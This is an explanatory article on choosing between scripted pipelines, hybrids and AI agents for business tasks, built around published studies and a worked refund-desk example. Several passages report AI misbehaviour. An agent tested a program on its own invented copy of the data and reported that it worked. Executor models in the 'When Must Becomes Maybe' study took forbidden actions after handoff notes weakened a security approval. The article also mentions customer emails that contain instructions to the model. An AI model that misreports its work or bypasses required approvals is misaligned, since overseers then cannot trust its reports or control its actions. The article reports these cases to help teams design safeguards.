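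Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published several of these measures for its assistant, which it built with OpenAI. In February 2024 it reported that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, with satisfaction on a par with human staff and 25% fewer repeat inquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that concentrating too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The company didn't publish figures for the decline, so outsiders can't tell whether the assistant gave wrong answers or handled cases that needed a person. The good averages from the first month didn't show whether the service was good enough.

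### Who pays for a wrong answer?

By most of these measures, the conversation that led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) would have been a success. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was explained on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel.

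The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, disagreed. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

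The decision isn't binding on other courts, but its reasoning didn't depend on the technology. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it could have been a script or a language model. A company that replaces an agent with a script is still responsible for the answers. But the script can insert the approved wording on refunds and deadlines, so the model doesn't have to rephrase the rule for each customer.

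Moffatt kept a screenshot of the conversation and spent months pursuing a few hundred dollars. Most customers would probably have given up, leaving the airline with no record of the mistake.

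## What do companies use for internal processes, and can an agent's work be turned into a script?

When a company automates its own paperwork, an employee usually sees the result first and can correct it, whereas Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer directly to a customer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that employees were the main users of 52% of the systems surveyed. Several developers said they had deliberately started inside the company because mistakes there do less harm and someone is on hand to step in.

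Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 developers. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in regular use or in a pilot.

### Mostly fixed steps

In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where software checked every change before it went live. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

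One of the 20 systems helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a patient's treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. An agent decides how to complete each task but can't change their order, so the design is a hybrid of a scripted pipeline and an agent. The team can't quickly test whether the system was right, and may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. So a second model rates the confidence of each answer, and experts check the doubtful ones along with a random sample of the rest.

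The teams said they fixed the steps so that they could control what the system did and experts could easily review it. They also said that models planned differently from one run to the next, made more errors on hard problems, and took too long on long runs. Many teams already had the steps because they were adapting a process that employees followed.

However, 83% of the developers who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work preferred the agent, though only 39% had made such a comparison. If the 31 people who answered a related question also answered this one, the 83% would be ten people out of twelve. Pan and colleagues also use "agent" broadly enough to include the 16 systems with fixed steps. The preference is therefore some evidence that language models are useful for these jobs, but it doesn't show that they work better when given more freedom.

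The sample has other limits. Pan and colleagues began with teams they knew professionally, found many survey respondents through events connected with Berkeley, and interviewed teams mostly in the Americas. They looked for successful deployments, so they can't say how many companies tried a fixed pipeline and gave up on it. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well over a year old. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

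According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established office automation platforms that let employees assemble workflows from ready-made blocks now also include blocks that call an agent, for example to summarize a message or send it to the right colleague. These blocks make hybrids easier to build, but their availability doesn't show how many companies use hybrids.

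### Six stages taken from the law

Sometimes the law supplies the steps. Customs officers classify every imported product under the Harmonized System, an international list of codes that determines how much duty the importer pays. The list is divided into chapters, then four-digit headings, then six-digit subheadings. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Chinese customs, built a pipeline that follows this structure and describe it in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*.

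1. A model reads the product description and extracts the material, form and function.
2. A search finds about 40 possible headings.
3. The model reads the text of these headings and keeps about ten.
4. Code loads the legal notes that apply to those ten, and the model keeps three. A note can rule out a heading that otherwise looks right.
5. The model chooses a six-digit subheading.
6. The model gives its three best codes, with arguments for and against each and quotations from the notes.

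A model that has to classify a stick-on plastic film for phone screens in one step often labels it "other articles of plastics", which is true but too general. In the fourth stage, the pipeline applies the rule that a specific heading takes priority over a general one, and classifies the product as self-adhesive plastic film.

On 632 products from an online marketplace, the pipeline's first choice matched the official answer 75.0% of the time at four digits and 64.2% at six. The right code was among its top three 91.5% of the time at four digits and 78.3% at six. In 102 of the 158 four-digit errors, the right heading was still a candidate at the fourth stage, but the model ranked another one above it. Most of these errors were therefore ranking mistakes within a step, which changing the order of the steps probably wouldn't have prevented.

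Some of the official answers are probably wrong too, including the one for the screen film, which the benchmark classifies under "other articles of plastics". A customs expert, working from another model's assessment, reviewed all 226 six-digit disagreements. The expert preferred the pipeline's answer in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34, thought professionals could disagree in 83, and found faulty data in the other 13. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pipeline's real accuracy is about 85.8%, but counting the 96 and the 13 as correct gives only 81.5%. Even that may be too high, because nobody checked whether the pipeline and the benchmark were both wrong in cases where they agreed.

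Zhang and colleagues didn't test an agent on the same measure. The best agent in the benchmark's original tests scored 46.8% on a harder measure, which required getting all ten digits of the American code right. The pipeline's results therefore show that fixed stages can work for a difficult legal task, but not that they work better than an agent.

### A robot and an agent on the same website

Companies were automating office work long before language models. Robotic process automation, for example, uses software that operates other programs through their screens, following fixed instructions about which buttons to click and which fields to copy. It suits old systems that other programs can't connect to directly.

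Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a robot and an agent that each downloaded breast-examination reports from a laboratory's website for a doctor in Brazil. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

| | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |
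| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed all five reports in the first round and found all five a week later. The paper also says that both systems downloaded every expected report for every patient, which can't be true of the agent's first round. The robot's mistakes came from code that sometimes read the wrong part of the page, and they stopped once the developers corrected the code. Nobody could identify a single cause for the agent's misses.

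The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already old by November 2026, so a better model might well have found all the reports. Agents are supposed to cope better when a page changes, but the website's layout stayed the same throughout, so the experiment couldn't test this.

An earlier comparison of office tasks, *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025), measured how long each design took to set up. The agent took about 10 minutes for one task and 15 for another, while the robot took 38 and 240. The developer spent 120 of those 240 minutes reading documentation and correcting their own mistake. The robot succeeded in all ten runs of each task, while the agent succeeded in nine runs of the first and six of the second.

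In a third task, the fields on a web form moved after every entry. The robot filled it in correctly all ten times, because its developer knew the fields would move and wrote instructions that didn't depend on their position. Fixed code can handle a change that someone anticipated. The agent also found the right fields, but its software froze before it could finish.

Quick setup matters when the workload is small. The robot in Brazil saved about 16 cents a report. If it took four hours longer to build than the agent, at $50 an hour, the extra work would pay for itself after about 1,270 reports, but the doctor had only 71. This estimate leaves out the value of her time and of the reports the agent missed.

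### From an agent's record to a playbook

A developer can use an agent to work out how to do a job the first few times, then use code to repeat what worked. *Progressive Crystallization*, by Malik (2026) of Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes a system of this kind that handles tens of thousands of faults a month in a large cloud network.

1. When a fault doesn't match any known procedure, an agent investigates. It can read whatever it needs, but has to wait for a person's approval before it changes anything. The system records the whole run, including every tool call and its result. Developers call this record a trace.
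2. If the repair works, software extracts a reusable procedure, or playbook, from the trace. It lists the tool calls in order, identifies which calls depend on the results of others, and finds the conditions on which the agent based its choices. It also replaces details such as the name of the device with blanks. An agent still runs the playbook.
3. After at least ten successful runs, code can take over the order of the steps. At least 90% of the runs must have used the same sequence of actions, with no safety violations and no recent case of a person overruling the agent. The new version must also pass tests generated from the old traces. The model now only interprets information, for instance by classifying an error message.
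4. After at least 50 successful runs of this hybrid, rules can replace the remaining model calls, if the model has classified consistently at least 99% of the time and the rules cover every input seen so far. A person reviews the rules first.

A playbook earns its independence through its own record. Installing a more capable model doesn't move it up a stage.

At launch, agents handled essentially every fault. Eight months later, plain code handled about 45% of playbook runs, hybrids 30% and agents 25%. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents had roughly doubled, so the total bill had fallen by about 40% or more. The new mix could account for the lower cost per incident. A hybrid run uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent run and plain code uses none, so the new mix would need about 28% as many tokens per incident as before.

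However, there was no control group, and cheaper models or easier incidents could have contributed. Malik also reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, but quality could have declined modestly while that rate stayed below 5%.

Malik argues that each stage is at least as safe as the one before it, since people can inspect and test code before it runs, and code does the same thing every time. That is a real advantage, but fifty clean runs are fairly weak evidence that the code has no mistakes to repeat. A playbook that goes wrong in one case out of twenty has an 8% chance of completing fifty runs without an error. In a company with hundreds of playbooks, a few faulty ones would probably pass, so the tests and human review have to catch them.

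### How soon does a generated program pay off?

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the exploration. A person writes a specification of the workflow, and a model uses it to write a short piece of code that fits into a template developers have already tested. Software then checks the code for security problems and syntax errors, runs it on trial data, and compares its output with known correct answers. If the code fails, the model tries again.

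Generating a program this way took about 9,600 tokens, while calling a model directly took 552 tokens per request. The program therefore breaks even after about 17 requests (9,600 ÷ 552). At 1,000 requests, direct calls would use 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as generating the program.

The saving is only worthwhile if the program is accurate. On 400 requests that each required choosing a function and filling in its inputs, 384 programs worked, and the checks caught the other 16 before anyone used them. Trooskens and colleagues don't give the accuracy of direct calls on this task, so we can't tell whether the programs were less accurate. They also describe the 16 as failed compilations out of 400, which suggests that the model wrote a new program for each request. In that case, the 57-fold saving is a projection for a program reused a thousand times, and nobody tested how well one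 program works on a thousand different requests.

In their more informative test, on 5,680 invoices, code that looked for fixed text patterns found only 20.3% of the important fields, such as the invoice number and the total. Code that fixed the order of the steps but called a model to read each field found 80.0%, the same share as a direct model call. It did better than the direct call on the individual items listed, with 80.4% against 74.5%. This second version was accurate because it still called the model, so the 57-fold saving doesn't apply to invoices.

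They apply the same division of labor to insurance approvals. In their example, a model extracts four facts from a patient's chart, including body mass index and whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. Code then applies the insurer's rules for a particular drug. If the model reports an impossible blood-sugar value, the case goes to a person, but this check would miss a value that is wrong but believable.

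*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) starts from traces, as Malik does, and counts the cost of producing them. An agent carried out between 14 and 17 examples of each of three chores, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off all the others. A second agent turned the traces into a program for each chore. The programs succeeded on all 30 new cases and the original agent on 29, and a typical run of a program cost 98 times less. Including the cost of producing the traces and writing the program, each program broke even after 31 to 50 runs. The new cases had different users and data but the same wordings that the agent had already seen, so the test doesn't show how the programs would handle a request phrased in a new way.

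In one failed early attempt, the second agent built its own copy of the music data in the traces, tested its program on the copy and reported that the program worked. In another, the program made all the right changes but never marked the task as finished. A shop's program could fail in the same way by paying a refund but leaving the complaint open.

None of these break-even figures includes anyone's time. The agent in García-Carrasco's tests cost about a quarter of a cent per run. If a developer spent one hour reviewing the program, at $50, it would take about 19,000 runs to save that much. The kettle shop's imaginary agent cost 30 cents a case, so the same review would pay for itself after about 170 cases. The teams Pan and colleagues studied often said that the cost of running models was negligible next to experts' wages. For such a team, speed and consistency may be better reasons than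 cost to turn an agent's work into code.

A generated pipeline can cost more to run than an agent. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derived pipelines from logs of past tool calls. The pipelines were more accurate and more consistent than agents but cost at least 24% more to run, probably because a model still had to choose a tool and its inputs at every tool step.

### Programs that take a shortcut

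Kumar and colleagues' hand-built pipelines did better on average than agents. For eight of their tasks, they had models write the pipelines instead. In one method, a strong model wrote a program based on successful runs. In another, it revised the pipeline over five rounds, using the failures from each round. They also tried replacing the hand-built tools with ones that a model derived from an agent's recorded reasoning.

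| | Average of eight tasks | Three story puzzles only |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built pipeline and tools | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Program written from successful runs, hand-built tools | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Pipeline revised over five rounds, hand-built tools | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Pipeline revised over five rounds, derived tools | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The revised pipelines' scores are somewhat inflated because Kumar and colleagues picked the best round using the same cases they report results on. Much of the improvement also came from shortcuts. Three of the eight tasks did not need a language model, and for these the strong model wrote programs, some hundreds of steps long, that used text patterns and systematic search instead of the tools. On trip planning, the score rose from 0.21 to 1.00 with some methods. Gains were much smaller on the story puzzles, which had no such shortcut.

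Most of the shortcuts also worked on new cases from the same benchmark, so calling them cheating would be unfair. A program that plans every trip correctly at almost no cost is a good result. But similar shortcuts may fail on customers' emails, which are less uniform than benchmark questions tend to be. For example, a refund program that looks for the word "cracked" would miss an email saying that a kettle "arrived in two pieces".

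A generated program that bypasses a tool can also bypass the rules the tool enforces. The shop's order tool might hide other customers' addresses or keep a log for the accountant. A program that reads the database directly could return the right answer every time and still break these rules, so the shop should not give it access to the database.

### When the surroundings change

A working program can fail when something it depends on changes. In Malik's system, an update to network equipment changed the format of a command's output, and a playbook in plain code could no longer parse it. The system moved the playbook back to the hybrid stage, where a model could interpret the new format. After a series of clean runs, the playbook returned to plain code.

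That failure was easy to detect because the code stopped working. Other changes make a program's output wrong without stopping it. In 2022, a revision of the Harmonized System added a heading for flat display panels. A program written in 2021 would have kept classifying phone screens as parts of phones.

A program can detect some of these problems by checking its surroundings before it acts. *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's work as a series of expected screens and actions. When the system replays the task, it compares the live screen with the expected one before each action, and the agent takes over if they don't match. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that replaying a task this way is 8.5 to 13 times faster than having the agent do it again.

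A program can also check each tool call before sending it. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reports tests with tools that changed the form of the requests they accepted. Software checked each call against the new form and used a model to repair only those that were invalid or incomplete. On one set of 200 requests, this raised the success rate from 58% to about 80% and fixed 33 of the 45 failures that the changes had caused. Only 27% of calls needed a repair, which kept the average added time to 3.5 seconds per request. A call that is still valid but now means something different would pass this check. If the courier starts using "delivered" for parcels waiting at a collection point, the refund program will start the 30-day limit too early for customers who haven't picked up their kettles.

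The finished work needs its own check, because every click can succeed and still produce the wrong document. *EchoPath* (2026), another system for replaying work on a screen, by default stores a run for reuse only after an outside evaluation of its output. To catch slow or silent changes, the shop can check a random sample of the program's cases, as it would with an agent's conversations, and track how many cases take each route. If the share of refused refunds doubles in a week, either the customers or the program's environment has changed.

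It also helps if the code can return nothing when it doesn't recognize the input. Kumar and colleagues allowed this when they replaced single model calls with code, and the original model call took over in those cases. They kept the code only if it rarely gave wrong answers on cases they had held back. Returning nothing requires one model call, but the rest of the pipeline can't recover from a wrong answer.

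Replacing the model in a hybrid also takes preparation, even if the new model is better in general. One team in Pan and colleagues' study had to keep older models running because newer ones broke its workflows.

When a program stops, whoever takes over needs to know what it has already done. Suppose the refund program pays a customer and then fails while updating the order. An agent that starts the case again from the customer's email might pay her twice. The program should save a record after each step, and the payment tool should refuse a second refund for the same item. The agent should also work under the same limits as the program. In Malik's design, an agent-run playbook needs a person's approval for changes, so a playbook that goes back to being run by an agent gets closer supervision when it is least reliable.

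An agent is well suited to take over from a script when the goal is the same but the steps have changed, such as when the laboratory redesigns its website. If the shop shortens its refund period or the tax authority changes a rate, an agent may find a way to finish the case under the old rule, so the case should go to a person who can decide what the new rule requires.

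## How should a team decide, task by task and step by step?

The kettle shop needs code for ordinary refunds, an agent for cases where the steps have changed, and a person for cases where the rules have changed. Its owner is therefore choosing a design for each step rather than for the whole task. Several software companies publish criteria for this choice, and each sells at least one of the options.

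### What the vendors ask

Microsoft's *Business plan for AI agents* tells companies not to use agents for predictable tasks, where ordinary code is faster and cheaper, or for answering questions from a fixed set of documents, where a simpler search system will do. A Salesforce guide for software architects starts with whether anyone can specify the whole path in advance. Salesforce's *Apply the Orchestration Density Framework to Your Next Automation Decision* uses plainer questions: can you draw every branch, can you write the rule for every decision, and does the work involve unstructured data such as emails?

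UiPath, which sells software robots for office work, begins with the type of input in *Agents vs. workflows*. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* instead starts with work that has resisted automation because it involves complex decisions, unwieldy rules or a lot of unstructured text.

| Company | Asks first | Where the cost of errors comes in | Sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Are the steps clear and repeatable? | Later, when scoring feasibility | Tools for building agents and workflows |
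| Salesforce | Can someone specify the whole path in advance? | Later, as approval gates for irreversible actions | Rule-based automation and agents |
| UiPath | Is the input structured? | Only indirectly, under governance | Office robots and agents |
| OpenAI | Has this work resisted ordinary automation? | Later, as risk ratings for tools | Models and tools for building agents |

Microsoft, Salesforce, UiPath and OpenAI all accept that code suits predictable work, and the first three recommend hybrids. Salesforce calls it an "anti-pattern" to use an agent on a fixed path that needs no reasoning, though it loses little by saying so because it also sells rule-based tools. OpenAI, which earns money from model calls, gives the alternative one sentence, saying that when a task doesn't call for an agent, "a deterministic solution may suffice."

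Their examples conflict more than their principles do. OpenAI names refund approval as a good job for an agent, while under Salesforce's test a refund deadline is a rule for code. Each is right about a different part of the refund. UiPath gives support-ticket triage to agents because it considers the task too ambiguous for a fixed path, but a pipeline can sort tickets with one model call, since the steps can be known even when the input is messy. Salesforce also notes that a single AI step inside a fixed process may be enough.

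UiPath's *Best practices* also contradicts itself. It advises readers to look for repetitive, rule-based tasks to give to agents, but a table on the same page assigns repetitive, rule-based actions to workflows. "Start simple" can mean opposite things too. For Salesforce, the simple option is a rule-based flow. Microsoft tells developers to try a single agent before building a workflow, although it also tells them to write an ordinary function instead of an agent wherever they can.

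None of the four begins with how much damage an undetected error could do, and none explains how to weigh the expense of building a pipeline against the number of cases it will handle. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which sells no automation software, puts risk first. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells organizations to start with the scope of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much the agent decides for itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

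Microsoft's most useful question for developers is whether the model, the code or a person should decide what happens next. A team can answer it separately for each step.

### Five questions for each step

This procedure combines the published criteria with the evidence on guessing, the consequences of errors, and fixed pipelines. It is not an industry standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The team first divides the task wherever the kind of decision or the possible damage changes, then asks five questions about each part.

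1. **Can someone write down the steps?** If so, code should normally set the order, with model calls to read or write text. If not, the step may need an agent. One way to find out is to have two experienced employees separately describe how they would handle the same ten cases.
2. **Can anyone check the result before it takes effect?** A reliable check lets an agent try again until it succeeds. If only a person can judge the result, the system should produce a draft. If nobody can judge it in time, the step needs tighter limits.
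3. **Which constraints must always hold?** These belong in the tools and permissions, whichever design the team chooses. The team has to list them before the first run.
4. **What does an undetected error cost, and can someone undo it?** The answer determines what the system may do without asking.
5. **How often does the case recur, and how varied is it?** Frequent, similar cases repay the work of building a pipeline. Rare or varied ones may not, so an agent or an employee can handle them.

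*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds two considerations to the fourth question. The first is whether a competent person could review a decision in the time available. If not, the team must either let the system act without approval of each action or leave the step to people. The second is whether an adversary can influence the input. A model that correctly judges 97% of honest customers' photographs may do much worse once someone learns which photographs it accepts.

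The answers to these questions can conflict, often because they concern different kinds of freedom. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy in deciding how to reach a goal. The questions about steps and recurrence mainly concern autonomy, while those about constraints and the consequences of errors mainly concern the action-space. If nobody can list the steps but a mistake would be permanent, the team can give an agent wide freedom to investigate with read-only tools and leave the final action to code or a person.

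If the steps are known but the case comes up only twice a year, a pipeline may never save as much work as it takes to build. An agent can follow the written procedure instead, with firm limits still built into its tools. If cases are frequent but varied, code can handle the common kinds and send the rest elsewhere. If an error is expensive and nobody can check the result in time, a person should make the decision, even if an agent gathers the evidence. If these considerations still conflict, limits on damage should take priority over speed or convenience.

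Adding an approval gate doesn't change whether an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the action, not on who authorized it. For example, requiring an employee's approval may make a mistaken email less likely, but it doesn't make a sent email easier to recall.

### Three hybrid designs and how they fail

A pipeline can use an agent for one step. VentureBeat describes UiPath's version, in which an agent recommends an action, a person approves it and a rule-based robot carries it out. An agent step typically fails by returning a wrong answer in the right format. For example, if the agent returns "eligible" after looking at the wrong order, the rest of the pipeline will still process the refund. The agent should therefore return its evidence with its answer, such as the order number and the photograph, so that code can recheck what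 it can and the employee can judge the evidence.

An agent can also use whole pipelines as tools. In UiPath's *How developers can harness the best of RPA and agentic AI*, agents act on business systems only by calling robots. The usual danger is that the agent runs a correct pipeline at the wrong time. The shop's agent might call the refund pipeline and then the replacement pipeline, and both would run correctly, so the customer would get both a refund and a new kettle. OpenAI reports that some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. Each pipeline should check the state of the case before it starts, because the agent may have chosen the wrong one.

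In the remaining design, an agent chooses its own steps, but every action must pass a check in code. *NOMOS* (2026) describes how to turn a company's written policy into such checks. It stores the rules as data, so software can verify before launch that each rule fits the available tools, then replay old transcripts to find what the rules would have blocked. No model helps enforce the rules while the agent is working.

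These checks fail when they don't receive the fact they need. *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes that existing guards judge the tool call without the conversation. If the shop must offer a replacement before paying a refund, a request to refund order 4417 doesn't show whether the agent made the offer. PolicyGuard has another model read the whole conversation and block the call if a required step is missing. This supplies the missing information, but the check again depends on an unreliable model. Where possible, it is simpler to have code send the offer and record the customer's answer.

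A check can also pass and then go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) ties each permission to the information behind it. In its insurance example, a $7,200 revision stops a payment that the system had already allowed, because the earlier decision no longer applies. The shop could likewise stop a refund waiting in the overnight queue if a courier changes the delivery date.

### When "must" becomes "maybe"

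Hybrids often pass work from one model to another, and each handoff can weaken a requirement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,296 trials with six model configurations on invented office tasks. In one example, someone wants to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing.

A reviewing model with the full policy correctly identified the obstacle in every trial. A second model call wrote a note for the executor, a third call that chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy. The permissions never changed, so if the obstacle no longer affected the executor's choice, something had gone wrong in the handoff. The researchers varied how the note presented the obstacle.

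| What happened in the note | Requirement weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| It carried the requirement over directly | 0% | 0% |
| It summarized the work over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| It did the same but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| It left the approval for someone to settle later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| It repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
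| It fitted the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| It cited an earlier case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Often the subject stayed in the note but no longer prevented any action. In the vendor example, the approval was described in the note as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing, then asked to send the summary anyway.

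Sun and colleagues also took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executors. Without repairs, the executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. This fell to zero when the notes were repaired to state that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could provide it, and what to do in the meantime. Telling the executors to check for authorization instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the notes unrepaired, so another model reading them later could make the same mistake.

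The most useful of the four facts seems to be that the action is blocked. In a related test, adding only a "blocked" label cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite left it at 73.4%. Agents apparently disregard "security approval is missing" much more readily than "do not send".

These rates don't measure how often accidents happen in real offices, because the researchers deliberately wrote pressures such as deadlines into the notes, gave the executor a short list of actions, and told it to treat the note as authoritative. The rates also varied widely between models. In the main trials, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning did so 58.3% of the time. Still, a team can avoid the problem with little effort if code carries each unresolved requirement forward as a separate field and the tool checks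 the permission again before it acts. Salesforce advises against designs in which agents hand control to one another, and says that any such handoff should include the goal, context and state.

### A refund desk from complaint to payment

The kettle shop's refund desk shows why one task can need several designs. The shop handles 30 refunds a week, enough for a pipeline to pay for itself within months.

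| Step | What decides the design | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint | Wording varies, but the output is simple | One model call, with "unclear" as a possible answer |
| Find the customer and order | Known steps; a mistake could expose someone's address | Code, with proof of identity |
| Sort out unusual cases | Unknown steps, but little need to change anything | Agent that can search records and question the customer |
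| Judge the damage | No complete rule, and the customer supplies the evidence | Model proposes; an employee takes doubtful or expensive cases |
| Apply the deadline and limits | Exact rules that must always hold | Code |
| Pay the refund | Known steps; money is hard to recover | Code, with an overnight queue |
| Write the reply | Wording varies, but statements of policy must be right | Model writes around approved text |

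Suppose a customer writes that her kettle "arrived in two pieces" and attaches a photograph. A model call labels this as a damage claim. Code confirms her identity but finds two kettle orders in her account, so the case goes to the agent. The agent can search both orders, read the tracking data and ask her which kettle broke, but it can't issue a refund. Once she answers, it returns the order number, her exact words and the photograph, and lists any unresolved requirement in a separate field.

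Judging the damage is the hardest step to assign. Suppose the model judges 97% of photographs correctly, an employee is always right but takes $2 worth of time to check one, and a mistaken refund costs the shop the price of the kettle. For a kettle that costs P dollars, the expected loss from trusting the model is 0.03 × P, which exceeds $2 when P is above about $67. The employee should therefore check the photograph for an $80 kettle but not for a $50 one. The shop's rule that a person must approve refunds above $100 still applies.

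That calculation counts only wrong payments. A wrong refusal mainly hurts the customer, so the model shouldn't refuse a damage claim by itself. It can approve a small claim or pass the claim to a person. The shop also has to expect doctored photographs and emails that contain instructions to the model. The payment code should accept only the fields it needs from the email, and should limit both the amount paid to each customer and the daily total.

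Code then checks the delivery date, the price and whether the shop has already refunded the item. If everything passes, the refund enters the overnight queue. Before paying, the code repeats these checks, in case an employee sent a replacement that afternoon. The reply comes last, so that it reports what happened.

The answers look quite different for a software outage. Nobody can write down in advance the steps for tracing a slow website to a faulty cable or a bad update, but reading logs and comparing versions does no lasting harm, so an agent can have a great deal of freedom to investigate. Restarting a server or reversing an update changes the live system, so those actions should go through tested pipelines with their own checks, and through a person if there is time. Telling customers about the outage doesn't need an agent. In Salesforce's version of this example, a measurement determines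 whether there is an outage, the customer's category determines who hears about it, and a reviewed template supplies the message.

Deleting old customer data suits a script better than an agent. The steps are simple and the rule can be exact: delete records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years, unless there is an open dispute or a legal reason to keep them. A mistake may be permanent, so an agent's flexibility adds risk and almost no benefit. A script can list the records, stop if the number is far higher than last month's, and hide them for a while before erasing them, if the law allows the delay. An agent without permission to delete could help investigate why the number rose.

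### Testing the choice on old cases

These answers are only predictions until the team tests them. UiPath recommends building test sets from historical logs, and Microsoft recommends piloting the hardest steps first and deciding beforehand what result would justify continuing. The shop could switch off payments and run both a pipeline and an agent five times on each of 300 old complaints.

The two designs will probably agree on most cases, so an employee can concentrate on those where they differ. She should also check a sample where they agree, because both may make the same mistake, and she shouldn't assume the original decision was right. Replaying old emails also can't show how a customer would have answered a question that nobody asked, so the team needs simulated conversations or a live trial for steps that depend on the customer's replies.

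An average success rate doesn't show whether a system handles the same case consistently. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which a system succeeds on a task, then average the result over all tasks. A task the system completes in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one it completes in five out of ten scores 0. A task it always fails scores 1 because the outcome never varies, so the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate.

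They also vary the conditions by making tools time out, changing date formats or rewording a request. For the shop, "my kettle is cracked" and "there's a split down the side of it" should lead to the same decision. Both designs should be tested under these variations, because a pipeline can be perfectly repeatable on familiar wording and still fail when the wording changes.

A team should count severe errors separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as violating a separate, hard constraint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends examining the whole run rather than only its result, which would catch an agent that opens another customer's file while issuing a correct refund.

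A test with no severe errors doesn't rule them out. If none of 300 independent cases produces one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 30 refunds a week, that would be one severe error roughly every three weeks. Running the same 300 cases five times doesn't solve this, because repeated runs of one case aren't independent. The team should therefore build limits into the tools to guard against rare severe errors, however good the test results look.

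After the replay, the system can start live work by drafting a decision and reply for each case. An employee reads each draft, then sends, corrects or rejects it. Her corrections are useful test cases, but a low correction rate may only mean that she has stopped reading. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. The shop could also add a few drafts with known mistakes to her queue. If she catches them, the team can let the system act alone on the cases where a mistake would cost least and be easiest to reverse, and keep drafts for the rest.

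### When to give the system more freedom or less

A team should give an agent more latitude on the kinds of cases it has handled well. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex work at which it still reaches a chosen success rate. The shop could sort complaints by the number of orders involved. If it required 95% accuracy, and the agent's proposals were right 98% of the time for one order, 96% for two and 81% for three, the agent could act alone on complaints about one or two orders. The shop would need to set a stricter requirement when the price was higher or the action was harder to reverse.

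Published benchmarks can't replace these local results. The same study examined 43 agent benchmarks and found them concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Legal work accounted for only 0.3% of the examples and management for 1.4%. Malik, whose system turns successful agent runs into scripts, likewise warns that his thresholds for promoting a pattern come from one organization and that others should work out their own. He also notes that the system can promote a pattern too early if it has encountered too few variations of it.

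The team should narrow the system's latitude immediately after a single severe violation, even if the monthly average is excellent, or if it discovers that an action is harder to undo than it thought. If corrections, repeat complaints or unusual routes gradually increase, the team should investigate and return to drafts in the affected cases. It should do the same when the refund policy or a tool changes, or a new kind of customer appears, because the old record no longer describes the same job. For example, if customers start sending doctored photographs, the shop should stop relying on the 97% figure.

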